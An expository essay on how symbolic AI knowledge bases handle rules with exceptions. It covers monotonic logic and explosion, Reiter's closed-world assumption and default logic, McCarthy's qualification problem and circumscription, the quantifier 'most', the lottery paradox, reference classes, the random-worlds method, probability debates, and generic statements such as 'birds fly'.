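# Rules with exceptions in symbolic knowledge bases: from "for all" to "for most" and the problem of defeasible inference

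## Universal rules, and what one exception does to them

A symbolic knowledge base stores explicit statements in a formal language and has a procedure for drawing conclusions from them. In December 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and choose its actions by deduction. Sandewall (2008), in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, traces early AI work on rules with exceptions back to that proposal.

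General statements in logic ordinarily take the form "all A are B". Most of what people know about the everyday world has a weaker form, "A are normally B", as in "birds fly" or "boats carry people across rivers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* notes that Aristotle held that most reasoning concerns things that hold "always or for the most part", yet his logic covers only inferences that hold without exception.

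### A knowledge base in five lines

Here is a small knowledge base about birds, with each line in English beside it.

1. Robin(rosa): Rosa is a robin.
2. Bird(tweety): Tweety is a bird.
3. ∀x (Robin(x) → Bird(x)): all robins are birds.
4. ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x)): all penguins are birds.
5. ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)): all birds fly.

The predicates Robin, Bird, Penguin and Flies each stand for a property that an individual has or lacks. The symbol ∀ is the universal quantifier. "∀x" means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then", so line 5 means that any individual that is a bird flies. This is a strict rule, one that holds without exception. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨, used below, mean "not", "and" and "or" respectively.

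The lines together entail that Rosa flies, although no single line states it. A set of statements entails a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every model of the statements, meaning every possible situation in which they are all true. A program cannot inspect every model, so it searches for a proof, which is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom of logic, or a consequence of earlier sentences by a rule of inference. Here, lines 1 and 3 give Bird(rosa), and line 5 then gives Flies(rosa). In first-order logic, the logic of predicates and quantifiers used here, premises entail a conclusion exactly when there is a proof of it from them.

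The five lines do not entail that Tweety is a penguin or that Tweety is not, so ordinary logic leaves the question open. Many databases instead treat a simple positive fact as false if there is no proof of it, a practice Reiter (1977) described as the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*. His standard illustration, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), is an airline timetable. Somebody looks for a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, finds none, and concludes that there is none. The timetable does not list absent flights, and listing them would be impractical because far more pairs of cities lack a direct flight than have one.

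However, the closed-world assumption presumes complete knowledge. If the compilers of the timetable did not know whether the airline flew from Vancouver to Chicago, the assumption would still imply that there was no flight. In the bird example, it implies that Tweety is not a penguin, but also that Tweety is not a robin or any other kind of bird for which the base has a predicate. Adding the line "Tweety is a penguin or an ostrich" would then produce a contradiction, because neither half has a proof and the assumption therefore makes both false.

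### Why more premises never mean fewer conclusions

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In symbols, if A ⊢ q (there is a proof of q from the set of sentences A) and A ⊆ B (every sentence of A is also in B), then B ⊢ q. McCarthy gives the argument in *Circumscription* (1980). A proof of q from A uses only axioms, rules of inference and sentences of A. Since those sentences are also in B, the same proof is a proof of q from B.

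The same conclusion follows from looking at models. Because B contains every premise in A, any model of B is also a model of A. So if q is true in every model of A, it is true in every model of B.

This property is useful in mathematics, where Pythagoras's theorem should still hold after someone adds an axiom about circles. Reiter, following the logician Patrick Hayes, calls it the extension property and remarks drily that all "respectable" logics have it. The closed-world assumption lacks it, since it yields ¬Penguin(tweety) from the five lines, but that conclusion disappears once someone enters Penguin(tweety). A logic is nonmonotonic if a new premise can remove a conclusion that followed before. A conclusion is defeasible if it is reasonable on present information but can be removed in this way.

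### One penguin

Now add two true statements to the base.

6. ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)): no penguin flies.
7. Penguin(tweety): Tweety is a penguin.

Adding line 6 alone leaves the base consistent, but lines 4, 5 and 6 together entail that there are no penguins, since any penguin would have to both fly and not fly. Reiter calls these three rules inconsistent as they stand, which is right if we assume that penguins exist. Line 7 adds that Tweety is a penguin, which makes the base inconsistent, because lines 4 and 5 now entail that Tweety flies and line 6 entails that Tweety does not.

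An inconsistent base entails everything. Take any sentence at all, say that Rosa is made of granite:

- The base gives Flies(tweety).
- From that follows "Flies(tweety) ∨ Granite(rosa)", because "P or Q" follows from P.
- The base also gives ¬Flies(tweety), which rules out the first half.
- What remains is Granite(rosa).

The definition of entailment gives the same result. It requires a conclusion to be true in every model of the seven lines, and because no situation makes all seven true, any conclusion meets the requirement by default. Logicians call a logic with this property explosive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), classical logic and most of the standard alternatives to it are explosive.

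This matters in practice for a computer that stores a lot of information and draws inferences from it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions two common sources of contradictory data, clerical errors and the merging of several sources. Given enough time, a theorem prover that can find every proof would answer yes to any question put to a knowledge base with contradictory data, including questions unrelated to penguins. Paraconsistent logics give up explosion, so a contradiction no longer makes every statement provable, but they do not by themselves settle whether Tweety flies.

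Monotonicity also prevents us from repairing the base by keeping line 5 and adding an eighth line that makes penguins an exception to it. No added line can remove Flies(tweety) or make an inconsistent base consistent. Someone has to delete or rewrite a statement, and line 5 is the obvious candidate.

### Listing the exceptions

The obvious rewriting puts the exceptions into the rule:

5′. ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ostrich(x) ∧ … → Flies(x))

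This does restore consistency, since Tweety the penguin no longer meets the rule's condition. It fails on two other counts.

The first is the row of dots. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, extended the list in *The Exception Principle*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). His birds fly unless they are penguins or ostriches, are dead or caged, have broken wings, have their feet stuck in cement, or have had an experience so dreadful that they can no longer bring themselves to fly. He had used the example in a presidential address in 1982, and McCarthy drafted a reply, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), which concedes the point about lists. People think up some qualifications that nobody had heard of before. McCarthy writes that these can hardly be part of everyone's common sense, and that making the success of AI depend on finding them all would be unpromising.

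The second failure would remain even if someone completed the list. With line 7 removed again, the base records only that Tweety is a bird. Reiter shows that to prove Flies(tweety) from 5′, a program must first prove that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on down the list. The base has no information from which to prove any of this. It has a model in which Tweety is a penguin and does not fly, so it does not entail that Tweety flies. It entails only the disjunction that Tweety flies or is one of the listed exceptions. This matters because the general rule was wanted for birds about which nothing else is known. Each exception added to the list makes the rule more accurate but also adds something to prove before anyone can use it, so reducing the first failure worsens the second.

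The closed-world assumption would supply the missing negative facts, but with the drawback already described. Reiter proposed a narrower solution, the default rule, which applies unless something known rules it out. If we cannot prove that Tweety is an exception, we conclude that Tweety flies. This fixes the second failure but not the first, because his 1978 version of the rule still ends its list of exceptions with an ellipsis.

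One could also replace the whole list with a single condition, "unless something prevents it from flying". This does not help in ordinary deduction. As McCarthy observes in the draft, the rule would amount to "a bird can fly unless it can't", and a program would still have to prove that nothing prevents Tweety from flying.

Exceptions also limit how one can arrange classes in a hierarchy. Reiter gives an example in which animals divide into those that fly and those that crawl, with birds under the fliers and penguins under the birds. Penguins are an exception to the link from birds to fliers, and no other path connects them to animals. So we can't use the hierarchy to establish that a penguin is an animal, even though all penguins are.

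### Rowboats, bridges and leaks

Rules about actions have the same trouble with exceptions as rules about birds. McCarthy met it in planning and named it the qualification problem, meaning that the conditions under which a practical rule holds cannot all be listed. His example in *Circumscription* is crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken, and fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. In an earlier paper, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), McCarthy imagines a critic who insists on a clause about a passing hawk dropping cow dung on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

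Others had noticed the same thing. Sandewall quotes his own report on a programming system he built in 1967, where he wrote that there are many exceptional circumstances and that nobody can enumerate them all. His example was the ceiling falling down. He introduced an operator called "unless" to handle such exceptions.

McCarthy's fullest treatment uses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. If cannibals ever outnumber missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries there. The usual formal version, due to Saul Amarel, represents each situation with three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and eleven crossings solve it.

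McCarthy asks what justifies going from the English text to those three digits. Part of the answer is ordinary background knowledge, such as the fact that rowing across a river does not change how many missionaries there are. Even if all of that is written out in logic too, a gap remains, which McCarthy illustrates with a puzzle-solver who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. Told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies that it doesn't say there isn't one. When bridges are ruled out, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. Shown the official solution, he objects that the boat may leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster may swallow it.

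He is right about the logic. "There is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak" contradicts nothing in the puzzle. The text has models with bridges and models with leaks, so it does not entail that the three-digit version is correct. Adding a clause stating that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat is not an acceptable fix. McCarthy calls that cheating, since people solve the puzzle without one.

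A blanket closed-world assumption is not enough, because McCarthy's two kinds of suggestion need opposite treatment. Assuming that nothing exists except what the text mentions rules out the bridge and the helicopter, but it also rules out the oars. McCarthy therefore changes the rule to say that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The things that might prevent it, such as a leak or a lack of oars, become objects in their own right, and one assumes no more of them than the facts require. Circumscription is his formal method for making that assumption. In a puzzle, the assumption works like a rule of inference, because by convention nothing is relevant beyond the text and common knowledge. For real people at a real river, it would be a hypothesis, which a sensible person might check by inspecting the boat.

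### Minsky's objection to logic

The other source of the problem was Minsky's (1974) attack on logic in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. He proposed storing knowledge in "frames", descriptions of stereotyped situations whose slots are already filled with typical values, and closed with a section on why he thought logic would not work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "monotonicity" apparently first appeared in print there.

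Minsky argues that every axiom in a logical system is permissive, meaning that it allows further inferences and forbids none. A system with enough axioms to deduce what is needed will also deduce far too much else. Adding axioms about which conclusions are relevant doesn't help, because the system still produces all the unwanted theorems, together with "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". His example is a machine crossing the road. It should not cross if a car is coming, but it cannot wait for a proof that no car is coming, because there will usually be no such proof. "We need to represent 'usually'!" Minsky writes. PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt developed at MIT, allowed a program to try for a while to prove that a car was coming and to cross if it failed, but pure deduction has no equivalent procedure.

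He even doubted that consistency was desirable in a system that is still learning. People are never fully consistent, and in his view what matters is how they handle the conflicts they run into.

Much of Minsky's criticism is correct, and the part about monotonicity is a theorem. It is less clear that this part counts against logic as such, since it rules out only systems that reach conclusions solely by classical deduction. One can keep the formal language and change the definition of what follows from what, and McCarthy, along with Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle at MIT, read Minsky's paper as a challenge to do that. Minsky's other complaints, about finding the relevant facts and searching a large store of them, apply to any way of representing knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most AI researchers would now agree, and Minsky's own frames face the same difficulties.

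### Exceptions, doubt and vagueness

A rule with exceptions is different from a rule that might be false or a rule that contains a vague word, though the three are easily confused. "Birds fly" certainly has exceptions. Everyone who accepts it knows about penguins, and nobody would give it up because another flightless species was discovered. New facts can overturn a conclusion about a particular bird while leaving the rule in place.

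A biologist who has examined two hundred birds on an island may suspect that every bird there carries a certain parasite. This is a strict rule, so one bird without the parasite refutes it. The biologist can reasonably assign the rule as a whole a probability of 0.9, but that is different from claiming that nine in ten of the birds carry the parasite. If the biologist were certain of the second claim, the strict rule would certainly be false.

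Vagueness is a separate problem. If a hen flaps up to a low branch, one may know the height, the distance and every wingbeat and still be unable to say whether it flies, because the word "flies" has no sharp boundary there. Minsky's own example is "near". It seems that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C, yet applying this rule without limit makes everything near everything else. Each step is plausible, but the small errors add up, even though no object is an exception. Fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, was designed for cases like the hen. It is little help with penguins, since "this penguin flies" is not partly true.

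McCarthy thought that neither probability nor fuzzy logic could handle exceptions. He found it hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge, given a story about missionaries and cannibals. His better argument was that people must set out the possibilities before they can assign probabilities to them, yet they settle on the normal reading of the puzzle, with no bridge and no sea monster, before such possibilities have occurred to them.

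That argument holds up, but it leaves more room for probability than McCarthy's tone suggests. Many early researchers treated nonmonotonic reasoning as a general method for handling uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the end of the 1980s programs could carry out full reasoning with numerical probabilities, which was clearly the better choice for many applications. Ignoring a possibility also doesn't always mean judging it improbable, since someone making a plan may reasonably disregard a considerable risk if they can do nothing useful about it.

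## What "most" says, and which inferences it does not support

Since "all birds fly" is false, the obvious replacement is "most birds fly". Penguins do not refute it, and it has an exact truth condition. Most As are B when the As that are B outnumber the As that are not:

|A ∩ B| > |A − B|

Here A ∩ B is the set of things that are both A and B, A − B is the set of As that are not B, and the bars mean "the number of members in". If there are 100 birds, "most birds fly" is true when 51 of them fly and false when 50 do.

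On this definition, "most" is a relation between two sets, and "all" is too, since all As are B when A − B is empty. Logicians call such relations generalized quantifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) traces the idea to Gottlob Frege, who invented modern predicate logic in the 1870s.

### First-order logic cannot express it

"All" and "some" can both be expressed with ∀ and the connectives, but "most" cannot. No first-order sentence about A and B is true in exactly those situations where most As are B, even if we consider only finite situations. This result is associated with *Generalized quantifiers and natural language* (Barwise and Cooper, 1981), one of the papers that brought generalized quantifiers into linguistics.

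The proof relies on the fact that a first-order sentence with quantifiers nested n deep can compare at most n individuals at once. Given any proposed sentence of this kind, we can build two worlds that contain only As. In both worlds, n of the As are not B, but the first world has n + 1 that are B and the second has n. "Most As are B" is therefore true only in the first.

Suppose two players play a game of n rounds. In each round the challenger picks an individual from either world, and the defender answers with one from the other world. The defender must answer a B with a B and a non-B with a non-B, and must give the same reply if the challenger returns to an individual already picked. The defender can always do this because each world has at least n individuals of each kind, enough to last n rounds. Roland Fraïssé and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht proved that if the defender has a winning strategy,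 the two worlds agree on every sentence whose quantifiers are nested at most n deep. The proposed sentence therefore has the same truth value in both worlds, so it does not mean "most As are B".

A quantifier meaning "most things" cannot express "most birds fly". In a world of 1,000 things, ten of which are birds that cannot fly, "most things are such that if they are birds, they fly" is true, because the 990 things that are not birds satisfy the conditional. "Most things are flying birds" would be false even if all ten birds flew. The quantifier has to take the set of birds and the set of things that fly as separate arguments.

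One can add such a quantifier to first-order logic with the truth condition above. Second-order logic, which quantifies over relations as well as individuals, can already express "most" for finite sets as the existence of a pairing that matches each A that is not B with a different A that is B and leaves at least one A that is B unmatched. By a theorem of Per Lindström, any logic stronger than first-order logic must lose at least one of two of its central properties. One is compactness, which guarantees that if a set of sentences has no model, some finite part of it has none.

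Checking "most birds fly" also takes more memory. A device that goes through the birds one by one needs only two states to check "all birds fly", but for "most" it needs memory that can grow with the count. Any ordinary database program has such memory, so a knowledge base can state that most birds fly. The harder question is what it may conclude from that.

### Chaining, conjunction and strengthening

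Strict rules can be chained, so if all As are B and all Bs are C, then all As are C. This inference fails if "all" is replaced with "most". Suppose there are ten As, of which nine are B, and 100 Bs, of which 91 are C. The nine Bs that are not C may be the same nine Bs that are A. If the tenth A is not C either, then no A is C, even though 90% of As are B and 91% of Bs are C.

If most As are B and most Bs are C, it does not follow that most As are C, because the As may be a small and unusual part of the Bs. *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) gives the example that high school dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed. We would not want to conclude from this that dropouts are typically employed, or that they are typically unemployed. The inference can fail even when the first premise is strict. All 21-year-olds are adults,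 and adults are typically married, but it does not follow that 21-year-olds are typically married. If the second premise is strict, the inference is valid, so if most As are B and all Bs are C, then most As are C. The inference can also hold when the second premise is about the As that are B, rather than Bs in general. If 90% of As are B, and 90% of the As that are B are C, then at least 81% of As are C.

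Conjunction fails too, because most birds can have each of several traits without any bird having all of them. Suppose there are 100 birds and ten traits, and the first ten birds lack only the first trait, the next ten lack only the second, and so on. Each trait belongs to 90% of the birds, but no bird has all ten. If "most" means only more than half, three birds and three traits are enough, with each bird lacking a different trait. Two majorities must overlap, so if most birds fly and most birds sing, some bird does both. But if 51 of 100 birds fly and 51 sing, as few as two may do both.

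Exceptions to different traits can fall on different birds, so their shares add up. If each of k traits is missing in a share e of the birds, the only guarantee is that at least 1 − ke of the birds have all k. Requiring 99% instead of 90% only raises the number of traits needed for a case in which no bird has them all from 10 to 100. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) likewise notes that reading "typically" as "more than half" breaks the rule for combining conclusions, and that a higher fixed threshold does not fix this. The failure does not depend on a contrived arrangement. If ten traits were independent of each other and each belonged to 90% of birds, only about 35% of birds would have all ten.

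The third inference that fails for "most" is adding a further condition. If all birds fly, then all small birds fly and all yellow birds fly. But if 90 of 100 birds fly, the other ten may be the only penguins, so "most penguins fly" does not follow, which is the result we want. The ten may also be the only yellow birds, so "most yellow birds fly" does not follow either, even though we don't think colour affects flight. The truth condition of "most" does not distinguish between the two cases.

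"Most birds fly" also does not imply its contrapositive, that most animals that don't fly are not birds. In an aviary with those 100 birds and five tortoises, most birds fly, but most of the animals that don't fly are birds.

### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the best-known form of the conjunction problem in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to accept that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. Together, these thousand conclusions imply that no ticket wins, which contradicts the fact that one does.

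The ten traits work the same way. If we know only that Tweety is one of the 100 birds, we can reasonably expect it to have each trait, but none of the 100 has all ten. Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, argues that the paradox is a serious problem for default reasoning and that none of the popular systems of the time handled all his examples. In one example, the knowledge base lists every kind of bird (emus, penguins, canaries and so on) and records some respect in which each kind is exceptional. If Tweety is typical in every respect, it therefore cannot belong to any kind of bird.

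Kyburg's own solution is to give up conjunction. In *Evidential and Practical Certainty* (1989) he accepts a statement when its probability on the evidence exceeds a level that depends on the context. He also accepts whatever follows from a single accepted statement, but not everything that follows from several. To be persuaded by an argument, we need the conjunction of its premises to be acceptable, not just each premise. This is consistent and accounts for how risks add up. But it is awkward for a knowledge base, because ordinary proofs routinely combine premises, and the system would have to check their joint probability in every proof it found. Even the proof that Rosa the robin flies used three premises.

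Another option is to draw no conclusion about any single ticket. Circumscription does this, as Bacchus and colleagues point out, because for each ticket it leaves open a case in which that ticket wins. They object that the lottery is a good use of default reasoning, since a person who buys a ticket should live on the assumption that it will lose.

### From a proportion to an individual

"Most birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" do not entail "Tweety flies", because both premises can be true when Tweety is one of the birds that do not fly. This holds even if 999,999 birds in a million fly. No monotonic logic can derive "Tweety flies" from premises that are consistent with Tweety not flying.

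A proportion can instead support a degree of belief. Philosophers call this step direct inference, and the standard account is Hans Reichenbach's, from 1949. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a doctor knows that Eric has jaundice and that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. The doctor should then believe to degree 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis. The reference class is the class the proportion describes, here patients with jaundice. When an individual belongs to several classes, Reichenbach advises using the narrowest one with suitable statistics.

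This makes conclusions defeasible in the way we want. In Kyburg's example, Tweety is at first what he calls a random member of the class of birds, meaning that we know nothing else about Tweety that bears on whether it flies. If almost all birds fly, we accept that Tweety flies. If we learn that Tweety is an emu, we use the figure for emus instead and accept that Tweety does not fly. If we then learn that Tweety is a "flemu", Kyburg's invented variety of emu that flies, we again accept that Tweety flies.

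Choosing the class is the hard part. The class made up of Eric and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients, and almost none of its members has hepatitis. By Reichenbach's rule, Eric almost certainly doesn't have hepatitis. One can find a class like this for nearly any question. Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock exclude such cases by barring classes defined with "or", but this also discards real information, such as the rate of a genetic disease among people who belong to either of two populations.

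The narrowest class may also have the least precise statistics. Suppose we know that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. If Tweety is a magpie, following the rule means replacing a useful range with one that is almost uninformative. Often there is also no narrowest class. Suppose Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily, and that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. If there are no figures for people with both, Kyburg's system puts Fred's risk somewhere between 0 and 1, although it would put it at 15% without the figure for smokers.

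### Counting worlds

Bacchus and colleagues developed the most thorough attempt to avoid choosing a class, which they call the random-worlds method. A world, in their sense, is one complete way of settling the facts for N individuals: which of them have each property, how they are related, and which of them each name refers to. The method treats all worlds of size N as equally likely. The degree of belief in a sentence φ, given a knowledge base KB, is then a matter of counting:

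Pr(φ | KB) = (worlds where φ and KB are both true) / (worlds where KB is true)

Since N is usually unknown but large, the final figure is the limit as N grows. Proportions in the knowledge base are approximate, because "exactly 80%" would absurdly imply that the number of jaundiced patients is a multiple of five. Each has a tolerance, which shrinks to zero after N has grown.

In any distribution of jaundice and hepatitis that fits the knowledge base, about 80% of jaundiced individuals have hepatitis. The name "Eric" can refer to any jaundiced individual, so "Eric has hepatitis" is true in about 80% of the worlds with that distribution. This gives 0.8 without anyone having to pick a reference class. The contrived class does not change this result, because its statistic was already true in almost every remaining world. In the magpie example, the result is between 0.7 and 0.8.

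For default rules, Bacchus and colleagues read "birds typically fly" as "the proportion of birds that fly is approximately 1", with a tolerance that shrinks to zero. Ernest Adams, and later Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl, had used probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 in a similar way. This reading restores conjunction, because any finite number of vanishing shares of exceptions still adds up to a vanishing share. In their system, Tweety the penguin does not fly, even if Tweety is also yellow. If birds are typically warm-blooded, it also follows that Tweety is warm-blooded, a conclusion that many other systems do not support once they have classed penguins as exceptional birds.

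The method also deals well with the lottery. If the base records the number of tickets, the degree of belief that a given ticket wins is one divided by that number. If it records only that there are very many, the degree of belief is 0 that a given ticket wins and 1 that some ticket does. Poole's base about birds, however, is inconsistent if "exceptional" means "a negligible share of all birds", because a finite number of exceptional kinds cannot then make up all birds. Bacchus and colleagues count this as a benefit, since it shows the user that the rules cannot all be true. That is fair given their reading of "typically", but people do say things like each of Poole's rules, which suggests that they don't mean "all but a negligible share".

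When two classes conflict, the method combines them. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose a share α of Quakers and a share β of Republicans are pacifists, and hardly anyone is both a Quaker and a Republican. Then the degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist is

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β))

If both shares are 0.8, the answer is about 0.94, because two independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion are stronger than one. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so that α is close to 1 and β is close to 0, there is no answer, because the result depends on which tolerance shrinks faster and the knowledge base does not specify which.

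The same formula gives a strange answer for Fred. If we assume that few heavy smokers have high cholesterol, his risk of heart disease is below 2%, lower than the rate for either group (15% and 9%). The formula treats 50% as neutral, so it counts both rates as evidence against heart disease. A doctor would compare them with the rate in the whole population, and if that rate were lower than both, would count them as evidence for heart disease. The method can use the population rate if the knowledge base contains it, but gives no warning if it is missing.

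Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including dependence on the choice of vocabulary. If the only predicate is "white" and the knowledge base contains no information, the degree of belief that a given object is white is 1/2. If the vocabulary instead divides "not white" into "red" and "blue", the degree of belief drops to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the object. Halpern and Koller later showed that essentially any interesting method that goes beyond deduction depends on vocabulary in some similar way.

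In its simplest form, the method also fails to generalize from samples. If 90% of the birds in a sample fly, it still gives a bird outside the sample a probability of 1/2 of flying. This is a serious gap, because figures such as "90% of birds fly" come from samples. Finally, computing the degrees of belief is in general even harder than deciding whether a first-order sentence is valid, which no algorithm can always do. It is often practical, though, when the knowledge base contains only names and one-place predicates such as Bird and Penguin.

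### Two senses of "most"

Reiter and Criscuolo doubted that proportions were the right place to start, and they distinguished two senses of "most". In "most voters prefer Carter", "most" means only "the majority of". Someone told that Maureen is a voter would not assume that she prefers Carter. "Most birds fly" is also true of the majority, but it describes a normal or prototypical bird as well, and someone told that Polly is a bird would be prepared to assume that Polly flies. Their test is to replace "most" with "typically", which sounds right in "typically birds fly" but not in "typically voters prefer Carter". Reiter's default logic deals only with the prototypical sense.

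Rich replied in *Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning* (1983) that the difference is one of degree. "Most people can see" has fewer exceptions than "most Southerners are Democrats", so she gives the first a strength of 0.99 and the second 0.8. Both are reasonable defaults, and a system that stores the numbers does not need a distinction that is hard to draw.

Rich is right that if 95% of voters preferred Carter, it would be sensible to assume that Maureen did. A system limited to prototypes would ignore that information. Her account works less well for the meaning of the sentences. Even at 95%, "typically voters prefer Carter" sounds odd, because preferring a particular candidate is not part of what makes someone a normal voter.

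### The case for using probabilities

Rich's proposal came early in a wider dispute about probability in AI. According to Parsons, the people who started the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in 1985, felt that the rest of the field was not considering probability fairly. The mainstream view was that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data.

Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, took the strongest position, that "probability is all that is needed", and argued that default logic makes better sense in a probabilistic framework. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), he treats a probability as a measure of belief in a particular context, so it does not require a long run of repeated cases. The statistician Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, issued the challenge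 that probability can do better anything the alternatives can do. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, revived an older proof that a few intuitive properties of belief lead to the axioms of probability. Anyone who prefers another numerical measure of belief can therefore be asked which of those properties they reject.

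Pearl did most to answer the practical objections. A full probability distribution over 20 yes-or-no facts takes more than a million numbers. Pearl developed networks that specify the probability of each fact given only the few facts that directly influence it. If no fact has more than three such influences, 160 numbers are enough.

Numbers can easily obscure the old problems, as they do in Rich's scheme, which uses certainty factors between −1 and 1 borrowed from the medical program MYCIN. Her system multiplies the factors along a chain of rules, so two rules of strength 0.9 give a conclusion of strength 0.81, although the example of the ten As shows that the true share may be zero. When rules conflict, the system subtracts one factor from the other, so a Quaker rule of 0.99 and a Republican rule of 0.8 make Bill a pacifist with strength 0.19. Subtraction would also weaken the conclusion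 that an ostrich cannot fly, so in that case the system checks that ostriches are a special case of birds and lets the ostrich rule override the rule for birds. That check is sensible, but it compares classes without using likelihoods. Rich grants that her approach raises new questions about how to assign the numbers when rules conflict.

McCarthy's reply rests on the river puzzle, which people read in the normal way before anyone has introduced a sample space, the list of possibilities to which probabilities attach. The example of the white, red and blue objects supports him, because the figures 1/2 and 1/3 came from a choice of predicates that somebody had to make before calculating anything.

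His reply is less convincing against a single rule with a number attached. "95% of attempts to cross by rowboat succeed" needs only two outcomes, success and failure, and it allows for leaks and sea monsters without listing them. If someone reports a leak, the 95% figure does not determine the chance of success in a leaking boat, so someone has to supply another number. But a system of default rules has no advantage here, since someone has to tell it that a leak can stop a boat.

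The system's purpose also matters. Kyburg remarks that if something serious depended on whether Tweety could fly, he would rather have even a vague idea of the proportion of birds that fly than know that birds "typically" do. But he also sees a need to accept some things outright. Suppose an engineer measures a distance as 23.40 by a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The engineer can take it as practically certain that the true distance is between 23.25 and 23.55, and design a bridge on that basis. Kyburg suspects that carrying a whole distribution of possible lengths into the design would become hopelessly complex in real situations. A default rule is just as convenient as the engineer's interval, but it comes with no estimate of how often it will be wrong.

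## What generic statements such as "birds fly" mean

"Birds fly" is a generic statement, a general sentence that has no quantifier word such as "all" or "most" and can be true despite exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives three English forms: "tigers are striped", "a tiger is striped" and "the tiger is striped".

Each of these forms also has non-generic uses. "Tigers are on the front lawn" has the same grammar as "tigers are striped", but it is about particular tigers. One test is to replace the subject with a wider class. If tigers are on the lawn, then animals are on the lawn, but tigers being striped does not mean that animals are striped.

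### Kinds and their members

"The dodo is extinct" is a statement about a kind. No individual dodo can be extinct, so a knowledge base should attach the property to the kind, as in Extinct(dodo), rather than to each member, as in ∀x (Dodo(x) → Extinct(x)). "Tigers are striped" is a characterizing statement because it generalizes over individual tigers. Only characterizing statements can have exceptions. From here on, "generic" refers only to these statements.

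The linguist Greg Carlson observed in 1977 that people cannot use a generic to answer "how many?" If someone asks how many ravens are black, we can reply "all ravens are" or "most ravens are", but not "ravens are black". Adverbs such as "usually" do not capture the meaning either. "Books are usually paperbacks" is true, but people tend to reject "books are paperbacks".

Most linguists represent a generic with an unpronounced operator called Gen:

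Gen x [Raven(x)] [Black(x)]

The first bracket, the restrictor, picks out what the statement is about, and the second, the scope, gives the property. Carlson originally used a one-place operator, which turned a property of individuals into a property of the kind. He gave it up because of sentences like "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific", which can mean either that typhoons in general start there or that the area in general produces typhoons. With a two-place operator, the restrictor contains typhoons on the first reading and situations in that part of the Pacific on the second. Only the first reading lets us infer anything about where a given typhoon began.

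Gen is a name for whatever a generic means, so writing it down does not yet explain when a generic is true.

### Why no proportion fits

Fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, yet people accept the generic "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". Over 80% of books are paperbacks, yet people reject "books are paperbacks". No single threshold for the share of members with the property can explain both judgments, because accepting the first sentence requires a threshold below 1% and rejecting the second requires one of at least 80%.

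A more flexible quantifier still fails if it becomes easier to satisfy as more members of the kind have the property. "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "ducks are female" is not, but every duck that lays eggs is female, so there are at least as many female ducks as egg-laying ones. Any such quantifier that makes the first sentence true therefore makes the second true as well.

Whether a generic statement is true may not depend on actual counts at all. Cohen (2022) points out in *Genericity* that "members of this club help each other in emergencies" can be true even if there has never been an emergency. "Supreme Court judges have a prime Social Security number" could be false even if every judge happened to have one.

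These verdicts come from linguists and philosophers, but other people mostly share them. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs*, found that adults accepted generics like "ducks lay eggs" 85% of the time and generics about rare dangers, like "mosquitoes carry malaria", 77% of the time, but generics like "books are paperbacks" only 38% of the time. However, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found that people endorsed some standard examples from the literature less than linguists had assumed.

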